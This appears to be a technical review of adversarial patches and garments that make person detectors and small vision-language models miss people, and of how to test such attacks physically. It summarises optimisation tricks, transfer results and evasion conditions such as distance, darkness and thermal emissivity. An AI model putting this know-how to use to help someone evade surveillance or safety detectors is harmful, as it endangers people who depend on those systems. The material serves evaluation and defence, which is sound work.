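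*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* explains that a patch loses fine detail when it looks smaller in the image, because neighbouring colours mix. In a row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, the differences between neighbours add up to 2.2. If the camera is far enough away to merge each pair into one pixel, the row becomes 0.55 and 0.45, which is almost uniform grey. In a smoother row of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the differences add up to only 0.6, and merging gives 0.25 and 0.75, so most of the contrast survives.

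### From a cardboard square to whole garments

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, a fast detector from 2017 that divides an image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates the probability that it contains any object, and a class score for each kind of object, such as a person or a dog. The researchers computed patches that lowered the objectness score, the person score, or the product of the two, and pasted them onto photographs of pedestrians.

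| Patch | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the person score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

Recall without a patch is 100% by definition, because Thys and colleagues took the detector's own boxes on the original photographs as the correct answers. The noise patch, which serves as a control, lowered recall by about 13 percentage points simply by covering part of each person. The best computed pattern lowered it by another 61 points.

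Thys and colleagues also printed a patch on cardboard and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked quite well but published no success rate for the filmed test.

A pattern computed for flat cardboard works poorly on clothes because they fold. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the cardboard patch on a T-shirt and found that its ASR against YOLOv2, the rate at which the detector missed the wearer, was only 18%. They then measured how a real shirt deforms as its wearer moves and added similar deformations to the simulated changes in the objective. The resulting pattern reached 57% on a real shirt filmed by a camera and 74% when applied digitally. The improvement on the real shirt suggests that the cardboard patch had failed largely because its simulation left out these deformations.

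Other researchers tried to make the patterns less conspicuous. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes patches made with BigGAN and StyleGAN, networks trained to generate realistic pictures. The attacker searches only among pictures that the generator can produce, so the result might look like an animal or a flower.

Tests disagree on whether the natural-looking patch is a weaker attack than the 2019 patch, as its narrower search would suggest. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, measured attacks on YOLOv2 by mean average precision (mAP), counting the detector's output without a patch as 100%. The natural-looking patch was weaker, leaving an mAP of 12.06%, compared with 5.66% for the 2019 patch. In Huang and colleagues' test, the natural-looking patch was stronger and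 made YOLOv2 miss 69% of people, compared with 53% for the 2019 patch. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues rendered clothed figures as seen from a raised camera, while Yan and colleagues pasted patches onto photographs.

A single patch on the chest can also go out of the camera's view when the wearer turns round. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, point out that covering a garment with copies of one patch does not fully solve this, because the camera then sees fragments of several copies. They instead computed a texture in which any large enough piece works as a patch, and had it made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses.

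Hu and colleagues filmed three volunteers turning slowly, indoors and outdoors, and labelled 192 frames for each garment by hand. They also tested fabric with random colours and fabric covered with copies of the earlier patches. They report that their garments significantly lowered the performance of several detectors, but three people are too few to show how the result varies with build or posture.

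Huang and colleagues' 2026 method combines many of these ideas. It computes a repeating texture for whole garments from photographs, rendered figures in random poses, and rendered sequences of a person moving. For the sequences, it adds a penalty when the detector finds the person again after a run of misses, and the penalty grows with the length of the run. Repeating the pattern creates seams, which the method places where the detector is least sensitive to changes in the texture.

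Against YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, the full method reached an ASR of 89.85%. Without the seam method, the varied poses and the penalty for finding the person again, it still reached 82.75%, so these three additions together contributed about seven percentage points.

Yan and colleagues extended the objective with terms aimed at box positions and at non-maximum suppression, the routine that deletes duplicate boxes. They say their duplicate-removal term makes confident boxes more likely to delete each other. This seems wrong, because minimising the term pushes the boxes apart, which makes deletion less likely. The routine also always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it cannot delete the last box around somebody standing alone. The term multiplies the boxes' confidence scores together, so it may help simply by lowering them. Yan and colleagues did find that removing any one of their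 three terms weakened the attack.

### Erasing the person or distracting the detector

A detector computes layers of intermediate values called features, some of which respond strongly to parts of a person, such as a head or a leg. One explanation of the attacks, suppression, is that the pattern weakens these responses until too little evidence of a person is left. The other, diversion, is that the person's features remain but the pattern produces a stronger response that draws the detector away from them.

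When Thys and colleagues minimised the person and objectness scores together, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 identified it as one. The bear's class score seemed to overpower the person's, which looks like diversion. The patch that lowered only the objectness score hid more people and did not become tied to another class, so a strong attack does not need diversion.

Some patches work without covering any part of a person. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that attackers can place anywhere in an image and that cut YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. Diversion is a natural explanation, but a distant patch could also suppress the features of a person it does not cover, because each feature in a deep network can depend on a large area of the image.

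Huang and colleagues argue that their new texture works by suppression. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to a network's output. For people in ordinary clothes, the heat covered the head, torso and limbs. For people wearing AdvReal, an earlier adversarial pattern by several of the same researchers, it was mostly on the patch. For people wearing the new texture, it was spread out and no longer followed the shape of the body. Huang and colleagues connect this with evidence that networks rely heavily on local shape.

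The heat maps support a difference between the two patterns, but they show only six samples. The other evidence is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest:

- *Strength of the features.* The average magnitude of the features was 3.207 with the new texture and 3.627 with AdvReal, a difference of 12%. They give no figure for ordinary clothes, so the comparison cannot show that either pattern suppressed features below their normal level.
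- *Missing boxes.* The new texture's ASR on YOLOv2 was 89.71% whether a correct box needed an IoU of 0.1 or 0.5. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of suppression, because a misplaced box would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. But AdvReal, their example of diversion, was almost as stable, at 53.90% and 54.10%. Both patterns made boxes disappear, which either mechanism could do.
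- *Cutting and rejoining.* AdvReal stopped working after the researchers cut the pattern up and joined it with smoother seams, while the new texture kept working. AdvReal may well depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. But the new texture had gone through this process during its own optimisation, so it should tolerate it whichever mechanism it uses.

Suppression and diversion probably both occur, depending on the patch. A more direct test would compare the features at the uncovered head and legs when a person wears an adversarial patch and when they wear a plain one. Weaker features with the adversarial patch would indicate suppression, while unchanged features alongside a missed detection would indicate diversion. The distinction matters for repair because blanking out the patch should restore detection if the patch works by diversion, but blanking out a whole garment could remove much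 of the remaining evidence of a person.

### Old patches on newer detectors

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) write in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that one perturbation can often fool several models. This has been less reliable with person detectors. Thys and colleagues said their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. To address poor transfer, Xu and colleagues computed a pattern against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together, giving more weight to whichever detector was currently harder to fool.

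Huang and colleagues tested patches that earlier researchers had computed for YOLOv2 on detectors released years later. They put the patches on rendered figures and ran YOLOv2 and the smallest versions of YOLOv8 (2023), YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLOv12 (2025). The table shows the share of people each detector still found. The YOLOv2 figures are 100% minus the reported attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the detector gives the wrong category, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or an IoU of 0.5 or less.

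| Pattern, computed for YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white (control) | 83.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 47.4% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 49.5% | 95.6% | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| Natural-looking patch | 30.9% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Whole-garment texture | 60.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
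| AdvReal | 45.9% | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 10.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

Four of the five older patterns in the table left recall at 92% or more on every newer detector, and so did two others that Huang and colleagues tested. Only AdvReal lowered recall noticeably more. The natural-looking patch, which was the strongest older pattern against YOLOv2, had the least effect on YOLOv8n.

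The patterns may not have caused even these small losses. A plain white patch lowered YOLOv2's recall by about 17 percentage points, but Huang and colleagues did not report its effect on the newer detectors. If a white patch lowered YOLOv8n's recall to 92%, as the 2019 pattern did, then the pattern itself contributed nothing.

When Huang and colleagues required an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.9 for a detection to count, even the white patch had an attack success rate of 98.86% on YOLOv2, because hardly any box was accurate enough.

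The AdvSerial texture transferred much better to YOLOv8n, which missed more than a third of people, and YOLOv10n, which missed almost a third. On YOLOv12n, it did about as well as AdvReal, with recall of 92.4% against 92.6%.

The comparison also favours the new texture because Huang and colleagues computed it using backgrounds from the same collection of roadside footage as the test backgrounds. They computed it for raised cameras, whereas most of the older patterns were designed for street-level views. They tested only the smallest version of each newer detector, so the results may overstate the threat to larger versions, which they say are generally more robust.

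The paper reports two ranges of attack success rate on Faster R-CNN that cannot both be right for the same patch under the same conditions. In a table whose caption says all the patches came from YOLOv2, the new texture's rate is 76.62% to 79.24% at IoU thresholds up to 0.5. According to the text, attacks computed on YOLO detectors reached only 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN.

The lower range fits the other evidence better. In the same table, the older patches scored between 20% and 30% on Faster R-CNN at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 5.5% for plain white. The higher figures may come from a texture computed directly on Faster R-CNN, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The conflict is unresolved, so the 79% is not reliable evidence of transfer.

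Yan and colleagues report far stronger transfer among YOLO detectors, but their results are hard to interpret. Their text contradicts their table about which axis shows the detector under attack, so a patch computed for YOLOv2 could have left YOLOv8 with an mAP of either 12.35% or 0.34%. They also say that attacks generally worked better on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, than on the more varied MS-COCO, although every detector attacked with its own patch did worse on MS-COCO. Their comparison also has no plain or noise patch, so it is weaker evidence than Huang and colleagues' test.

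In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) ran six current detectors on 41 photographs of people wearing adversarial shirts designed against older models, and every detector found every person.

The age of a patch therefore matters a great deal, but the method of computing patches still works. Liang and colleagues adapted the objective that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 to compute a new patch for YOLO11s, a recent small detector. The patch made the detector fail in 78.3% of the images in which it had found the person behind a plain grey patch. A vendor who tests a new detector only with published patches could easily conclude that it is robust when it is not, so testers need to compute a new patch for the detector they are evaluating.

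### Transformers and detectors that take text

The tested YOLO detectors up to version 10 are built mainly from convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Transformers can compare distant parts directly. The measured results don't show that this reliably protects them against patches, though it might let them recognise a person from the head and legs even if a patch spoils the torso.

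Huang and colleagues included Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, in their transfer tests. Textures computed on YOLO detectors had an ASR of 16.19% to 61.90% against it, while textures computed on Deformable DETR reached about 74% against YOLO detectors. Transfer in one direction is therefore a poor guide to transfer in the other. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also reports that an attack using only the detector's returned scores substantially suppressed detections by YOLOS, another transformer detector, though the targets included objects such as boats and bicycles.

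Liang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used full knowledge of each of 11 models to compute a separate patch for it, then pasted the patch onto photographs containing exactly one person. Besides ordinary detectors, they tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a piece of text describes, and small vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box.

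Liang and colleagues used conditional attack success rate (ASR) to remove the effect of merely covering the person. They took the images in which the model still detected the person behind a plain grey patch, and calculated the share in which it failed once the adversarial patch replaced the grey one. They also recorded whether the model produced no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else.

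| Model | Type | Conditional ASR | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | ordinary | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | ordinary | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | ordinary, transformer | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
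| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

RT-DETRv2, a transformer, failed almost as often as YOLO26s. Detectors that match images to text aren't reliably more robust either. YOLO-World failed on 18% of images, but both versions of Grounding DINO failed on more than half. Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the individual model than on its type.

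They trace much of the variation among vision-language models to how each model writes its answer. InternVL3-2B has to produce a special symbol before giving a box, so the attack can remove the box by making that symbol unlikely. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, and it always gave a box, which the attack could only move.

A model that always outputs a box can look more robust than it is. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The attack had displaced most of the model's boxes, but usually not far enough to fail the easier test. An alarm that only has to detect whether somebody is present could tolerate this, but a tracker that relies on accurate positions might not.

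The wording of the request also affects the failure rate. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate in the main test, at 9.2%, but its rate rose to 42.7% with the same patch when the request began with "Identify" instead of "Locate" and had a few other small wording changes. InternVL3-2B's rate fell from 57.7% to 28.0% with another phrasing. A ranking of models based on one request could therefore change when an operator rewords the request.

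The kind of failure also changed with the setting. On street photographs taken from vehicles, Grounding DINO Tiny failed about as often as before, but the share of images with no box fell from 49.4% to 8.8%. In most failures, it now put a box in the wrong place.

These attacks were all digital and white-box, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether a patch computed for one model worked on another.

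Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous than no box, because a system that is supposed to receive a detection can register that none arrived. That makes sense for a robot asked to find a person. But a surveillance camera in an empty corridor should report nothing for most of the night, so its operator cannot distinguish a successful attack from a quiet hour. A box in the wrong place would at least make someone look at the screen.

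## Whether attacks work on real cameras, and how to test it

Liang and colleagues pasted their patches onto digital photographs, so the patterns were never printed on cloth or filmed by a camera. With a real garment, distance, folds, light and the camera's software alter the pattern before it reaches the detector, and most of these changes weaken it. They also degrade the image of the person, who becomes harder to detect with or without a pattern, so a physical test has to separate the two effects.

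### From cloth to pixels

The further away a garment is, the fewer pixels record its pattern. Huang and colleagues filmed their AdvSerial clothing with a Hikvision surveillance camera that records 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and covers a horizontal angle of 87.6°. At a distance $d$, the width of the scene in the picture is

$$W=2d\tan\left(\frac{87.6^\circ}{2}\right)\approx 1.92\,d .$$

Suppose the visible front of a jumper is 50 cm wide and 70 cm tall and squarely faces this camera.

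| | 5 m away | 30 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the scene | 9.6 m | 57.5 m |
| Pixels per metre | 200 | 33 |
| Jumper in the recorded frame | 100 × 140 = 14,000 pixels | 16.7 × 23.4 ≈ 390 pixels |
| Jumper after shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide | 33.4 × 46.7 ≈ 1,560 pixels | 5.6 × 7.8 ≈ 43 pixels |
| A 2 cm stripe in the recorded frame | 4 pixels | 0.7 of a pixel |

The fourth row matters because many detectors shrink the frame before searching it. Yan and colleagues, for example, used an input of 640 × 640 pixels. At 30 m the jumper has one thirty-sixth of the pixels it had at 5 m, and the stripe is narrower than a pixel, so its colour mixes with the colours beside it. The calculation ignores lens distortion, which would change the pixel counts more than the ratio between them.

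Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that existing adversarial patterns often had limited effect at medium to long distances. They attribute this partly to the simulations researchers use to compute the patterns, in which a distant pattern looks different from a printed one at the same distance. They also found that optimizing a pattern for one distance can weaken it at another. They report that their own patterns overcame both problems in physical tests against YOLOv5, Deformable DETR and Mask R-CNN.

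Viewing angle reduces the pixel count further. A flat pattern turned by an angle $\theta$ away from the camera appears at $\cos\theta$ of its full width, which is half at 60°. A high camera shortens the garment's apparent height in the same way. Huang and colleagues mounted a camera 5 m above the ground, so it viewed a person 5 m away at a downward angle of about 45° and one 30 m away at 9.5°. The camera therefore saw clothing most obliquely on the nearest people, who covered the most pixels.

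Cloth also bends, which is why the 2019 cardboard pattern worked poorly on a T-shirt. *UV-Attack* (2025) explains that neither a rigid 3D model nor shifting, scaling and shearing a flat image can easily reproduce how clothes distort. Those methods suit road signs and cars better.

Light changes the contrast of the pattern. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark for patches on road signs, approximate the effect with

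$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta ,$$

where $P$ is the brightness of a patch pixel between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the darkest level. They estimate both numbers from the sign in each photograph, whose true colours they know. If black areas of the sign come out at 0.2 and white areas at 0.6, then $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Two patch colours that differ by 0.5 on paper would then differ by only 0.2 in the picture.

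The camera then processes what the sensor records. Its image signal processor fills in missing colours, corrects the white balance, removes noise and sharpens edges, and manufacturers do all of this differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, argue that earlier attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce because they ignored this step.

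Finally, surveillance cameras nearly always compress their video. Common formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, which would leave the jumper at 30 m with about 100 colour values. They also discard faint detail, and discard more of it when an operator chooses a low bitrate (data per second) to save storage. Huang and colleagues report their camera's sensor, lens and frame rate but not its compression setting. Repeating the test at another bitrate might well give a different result.

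### Filming people in adversarial clothing

Huang and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. They mounted the camera 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors, and recorded five videos in each setting of people standing, walking, running and moving in other ways. They had computed the new texture for YOLOv5n. The table compares the share of people missed in these videos with the share missed in the team's tests on computer-rendered figures, which used the same definition of a failed detection but a different detector, YOLOv2.

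| Clothing | Rendered figures | Filmed, standing | Filmed, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (plain white when rendered, ordinary clothes when filmed) | 17.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural-looking patch | 69.1% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| AdvReal | 54.1% | 85.6% | 42.7% |
| Older whole-garment texture | 40.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 91.3% | 64.4% |

These attacks can work on a real surveillance camera. The detector never missed anyone in ordinary clothes, so the adversarial clothing caused all of the misses. The new texture hid most people even when they walked. It outperformed the older whole-garment texture only on people who were moving, as people on a street usually are.

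The 64% miss rate is also the share of frames in which the detector misses a walking person, not the share of people who escape notice. At the camera's 25 frames a second, the detector would still find a walking person about nine times a second. An alarm that needs only one detection would probably go off almost at once, unless the misses came in long runs. Huang and colleagues designed their texture to produce such runs.

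The three older patterns ranked in the opposite order on film from their order on rendered figures. The natural-looking patch was the strongest of the three on rendered figures and by far the weakest on real clothing. The change of detector may explain some of this, although patterns usually weaken on a detector they were not computed for, and two of these became stronger. Anyone who used the rendered results to choose which attack to defend against would have chosen the wrong one.

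AdvSerial also worked less well from behind with a real camera than in simulation. In the simulation, with virtual cameras 10 m from the person, it succeeded at least 95% of the time from every rear angle. With a real camera 3 m away, its success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell close to zero at some rear angles, and it also weakened against YOLOv5 at some rear angles.

Results differ even between simulations. In the one with virtual cameras, AdvSerial had a success rate of nearly 100% at downward angles up to 60°. Huang and colleagues used a second simulation to vary the weather, with the angle fixed at 60°. Success rates there were between 29% and 46% in sunshine, depending on which detector they had computed the pattern for. They advise operators to mount cameras steeper than 45° because the head and shoulders then hide part of the torso. The first simulation hardly supports that figure,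 since success dropped substantially only beyond 60° and was still 57% when the camera pointed almost straight down.

Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking between 5 and 30 m from the outdoor camera, in good and poor light. When the person wore the adversarial clothing, detection confidence fell with distance. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly scored the person below 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected the person only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were less affected at close range. But poor light also shortened the detectors' reliable range by 2 to 5 m when the person wore ordinary clothes. Huang and colleagues claim the adversarial clothing is highly effective up to 40 m, 10 m beyond the longest distance they filmed.

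### How much strength a pattern loses outside the computer

Most research still concentrates on digital attacks, according to Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, because physical ones are harder to carry out. Three studies of clothing or wearable patches report both kinds of result:

| Study | Digital success | Physical success | Difference |
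|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (2019) | 74% on YOLOv2 | 57% on YOLOv2 | 17 points |
| *DAP* (2024) | 82% on YOLOv7 | 65% on YOLOv3-tiny | 17 points |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 90% on YOLOv5n | 75% on YOLOv5 | 15 points |

The *DAP* figures come from Guesmi and colleagues (2024), who ran the physical test on smart cameras with a built-in detector. The similar differences are probably a coincidence, because *DAP* used two different detectors and each team chose its own distances, poses and lighting. All three sets of figures come from teams presenting a new attack, who have little reason to film it in conditions where it fails.

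The *REAP* benchmark gives a less favourable estimate, because Hingun and colleagues tested attacks they had not invented on a large collection of ordinary street photographs. They labelled 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 images and worked out how a patch would look on each sign, given the sign's position, tilt and lighting. To check the method, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the photographs with their renderings. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.72 when they only moved and resized the patch, and 1.13 when they also allowed for perspective.

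In a realistic simulation, existing attacks failed on most images, although they had succeeded nearly 100% of the time on simpler benchmarks. Success in a simple simulation correlated poorly with success in the realistic one. Lighting and patch placement mattered most, and perspective somewhat less.

These results on signs apply only partly to people. A sign is flat and rigid, so it is an easier surface to attack than a jumper, and attacks on clothing might do even worse. But a patterned garment can cover most of a person, while a patch covers only part of a sign. The poor correlation between simple and realistic tests carries over better, and the reversed order of Huang and colleagues' older patterns is consistent with it.

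### Short distances, flat screens and different cameras

Yan and colleagues tested their transferable patch at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. Volunteers wore a printed square 24 cm wide and stood facing the camera or turned 30° to either side. The team ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations and found the patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 m. Few surveillance cameras are that close to people, although the team describes 1.5 m as a typical far range in surveillance. On the Hikvision camera, the square would be about 160 pixels wide at 1.5 m and 8 pixels wide at 30 m. The test shows that the patch still works when printed, but it provides very little evidence about how the patch would perform against a camera mounted on a lamp post.

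Twenty trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in 16 of 20 independent trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 160 successes in 200 trials, the range narrows to 74–85%. Yan and colleagues write that the detector failed completely when volunteers wore the patch, but call the results at 30° merely acceptable.

A person in a filmed test never stands in exactly the same place twice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* avoids this problem by using life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and a flat screen. The researchers fixed both in place in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed one patch after another on the screen, so only the pattern changed. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 m and the angle by up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically. Each series included a blank screen and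 random noise, to measure how much the screen alone hid the figure.

At greater distances, the detector's score for the cut-out generally fell even without a patch, and the computed patches generally had less effect. But the results were erratic, with large spikes at some distances. The researchers suggest that imaging losses and ambient light may be responsible. Because the results were erratic even with lighting, position and pose controlled, a single success filmed on a street is weak evidence that an attack works reliably there.

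The same study tested whether patches made for YOLOv2 transfer to other detectors. In digital tests, one patch reduced YOLOv5n's average precision from 100% to 27%, while random noise reduced it only to 92%. The researchers repeated the transfer tests physically, but the patches performed too poorly for them to report the results. When real people held the patches, most changes of position and rotation made the attack fail. These weaknesses lower the threat to an ordinary site, where an attacker would usually have to rely on transfer.

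The screen is best for comparing two patterns or two detectors. A tester would still need cloth and real people to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

Wei and colleagues varied the camera instead. They trained two components against each other, one to improve the patch and the other to adjust a simulated image processor so that the patch would fail. They report that the resulting patch hid people on two cameras and four smartphones, using an earlier patch called T-SEA as the baseline on all six devices. In Yan and colleagues' purely digital comparison, the patch was weaker than T-SEA on six of eight detectors, but a digital comparison cannot show an advantage that appears only when the camera changes.

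### Counting only the misses that the pattern caused

Huang and colleagues filmed videos in which the detector found everyone in ordinary clothes, so they could attribute every miss to the adversarial clothing. They also ran simulated weather tests, in which the detector missed some figures even without adversarial clothing. They placed the figures 8 to 12 m from the camera, viewed them from eight directions, and measured how often the detector missed them with and without the adversarial clothing.

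If $b$ is the share of people missed in ordinary clothes and $a$ is the share missed with the pattern, the share of otherwise detectable people whom the pattern hid is

$$h=\frac{a-b}{1-b},$$

provided that everyone missed in ordinary clothes stays missed. The last column applies this formula to the pattern computed for YOLOv2.

| Simulated weather | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed with the pattern | Hidden by the pattern, among people otherwise detected |
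|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 41.7% | 38% |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 43.1% | 39% |
| Foggy rain | 13.9% | 59.4% | 53% |
| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 79.2% | 70% |

The 79.2% on a clear night includes people the detector would have missed even without the pattern, who make up nearly a third of people in that setting. When these misses are corrected for, the pattern still works much better at night than in sunshine. Darkness therefore seems to strengthen the attack in this simulation, as well as hiding people by itself.

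The formula gives the lowest possible value, because a bold pattern might also make some people easier to detect. Suppose 100 people walk past at night, and the detector misses 30 of them in ordinary clothes and 79 when they wear the pattern. If all 30 are among the 79, the pattern hid 49 of the 70 detectable people, or 70%. If only 9 of the 30 are among the 79, the smallest possible overlap, the pattern hid all 70. A tester can find the exact value by recording the result for each person in both outfits instead of publishing only the two totals.

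An attack that does nothing can look dangerous if no one measures how often the detector fails without it. Huang and colleagues also ran the older AdvReal pattern against Sparse4D-v3, a detector for vehicles that combines several cameras and successive frames. The reported attack success rate was 36.2%, but the detector failed 36.0% of the time with no attack.

Some studies, such as the one by Yan and colleagues, leave out the detector's baseline errors by counting its output without a patch as 100%. This is a reasonable way to compare patches, but an operator reading the result would not learn that the detector was already missing a third of people in the dark.

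The weather tests also did not include a plain or randomly patterned garment of the same cut, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern.

### What a system test should report

Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange tests of surveillance attacks in five stages. They note that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. For each stage, the right-hand column lists something a buyer could ask a supplier to report.

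| Stage | What it adds | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital tests | One model, scored frame by frame | Detector version, confidence threshold, definition of success, and whether the testers computed the pattern for this detector |
| 2. Laboratory tests | A printed or wearable pattern at short range | Number of people and trials, and results for ordinary and plain garments |
| 3. Operational variation | Different distances, cameras and image processing | A separate miss rate for each distance, viewing angle, light level, camera and bitrate |
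| 4. Persistence over time | Tracking, identity and success over many frames | Longest unbroken run of misses, tracking errors, and whether the alarm went off |
| 5. Several sensors | Visible and thermal cameras, and clothing that the wearer can switch on | Results for each sensor and for the combined system, with the clothing on and off |

No study here completes every stage. Yan and colleagues' physical test stops at stage 2. The screen protocol adds distance and angle from stage 3, and Wei and colleagues add different cameras. Huang and colleagues cover distance and light with one real camera, but they ran their stage 4 tests in simulation. The stages work better as a checklist than as a sequence, because passing stage 4 in a simulator does not make up for skipping part of stage 3.

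The ladder also omits the clean baseline, which an operator needs, and its measures stop at the tracker, so they don't show whether somebody receives an alert. A system may raise the alarm in time even if it misses a person in 90% of frames, or fail to do so when it misses only 30% if its alert rule requires several seconds of unbroken detection.

A useful test at a single site could be fairly simple. Volunteers would walk the same route past the installed cameras three times, once in ordinary clothes, once in a plain garment and once in a patterned garment of the same cut, then repeat all three walks after dark. The testers would design the pattern to fool the site's own detector, keep the normal threshold and compression settings, and record whether the system raised an alert on each walk and how long it took. They should count walks or people rather than frames, because the hundreds of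 frames from one walk all show the same person in the same light.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article also explicitly requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial inputs. It does not set a pass mark or specify a distance, camera or baseline for testing, so technical standards will have to supply those.

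The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

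Annex III covers remote biometric identification but does not list person detection as such. Software that reports only that somebody is present would normally fall outside that category. Tracking by appearance is less clear-cut, because an embedding that captures body shape or gait could count as biometric data even without a name attached.

A system that detects people without identifying them can still be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic and critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, so a roadside system that stops traffic when it detects a pedestrian could well qualify. An intruder alarm at a private warehouse probably would not, although a burglar has a much stronger motive to defeat the alarm than a pedestrian has to defeat the roadside system.

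## Thermal and combined visible–infrared cameras

Ordinary cameras capture people poorly in the dark, and in Huang and colleagues' simulation, darkness also made adversarial clothing more effective. Operators who need to find people at night often add a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat and barely registers printed colour. A person then has to evade both cameras. Researchers have made garments that do this, though how well they work depends heavily on how the system combines the two images.

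### What a thermal camera measures

Every object emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it gets warmer. A thermal camera typically records wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, roughly 20 times longer than those of visible light, and produces a single grey-scale image. The brightness of a surface depends on its temperature and its emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off at that temperature. A surface with low emissivity also reflects more radiation from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total leaving it is

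$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $T$ the temperature of the surface in kelvin, $T_s$ the temperature of the surroundings and $\sigma$ a physical constant.

Suppose the outside of a jacket is at 30 °C and everything around it is at 20 °C. With an emissivity of 0.95, the jacket looks like a perfect emitter at 29.5 °C. With an emissivity of 0.1, it looks like one at 21 °C, although it is just as warm. (The formula covers all wavelengths, so a camera that records only some of them would give slightly different readings.)

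An attack on a thermal camera has to add heat, block it or change a surface's emissivity. Ink usually has little effect, because a dye that changes how cloth reflects visible light leaves its long-wave emissivity almost the same. Colour can still have an indirect effect, since dark cloth warms up more in sunshine. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes CDUPatch, a 2025 patch that exploits the link between printed colour and infrared response. Patches of this kind need extreme contrasts, such as black and white blocks, to make enough difference in the infrared image.

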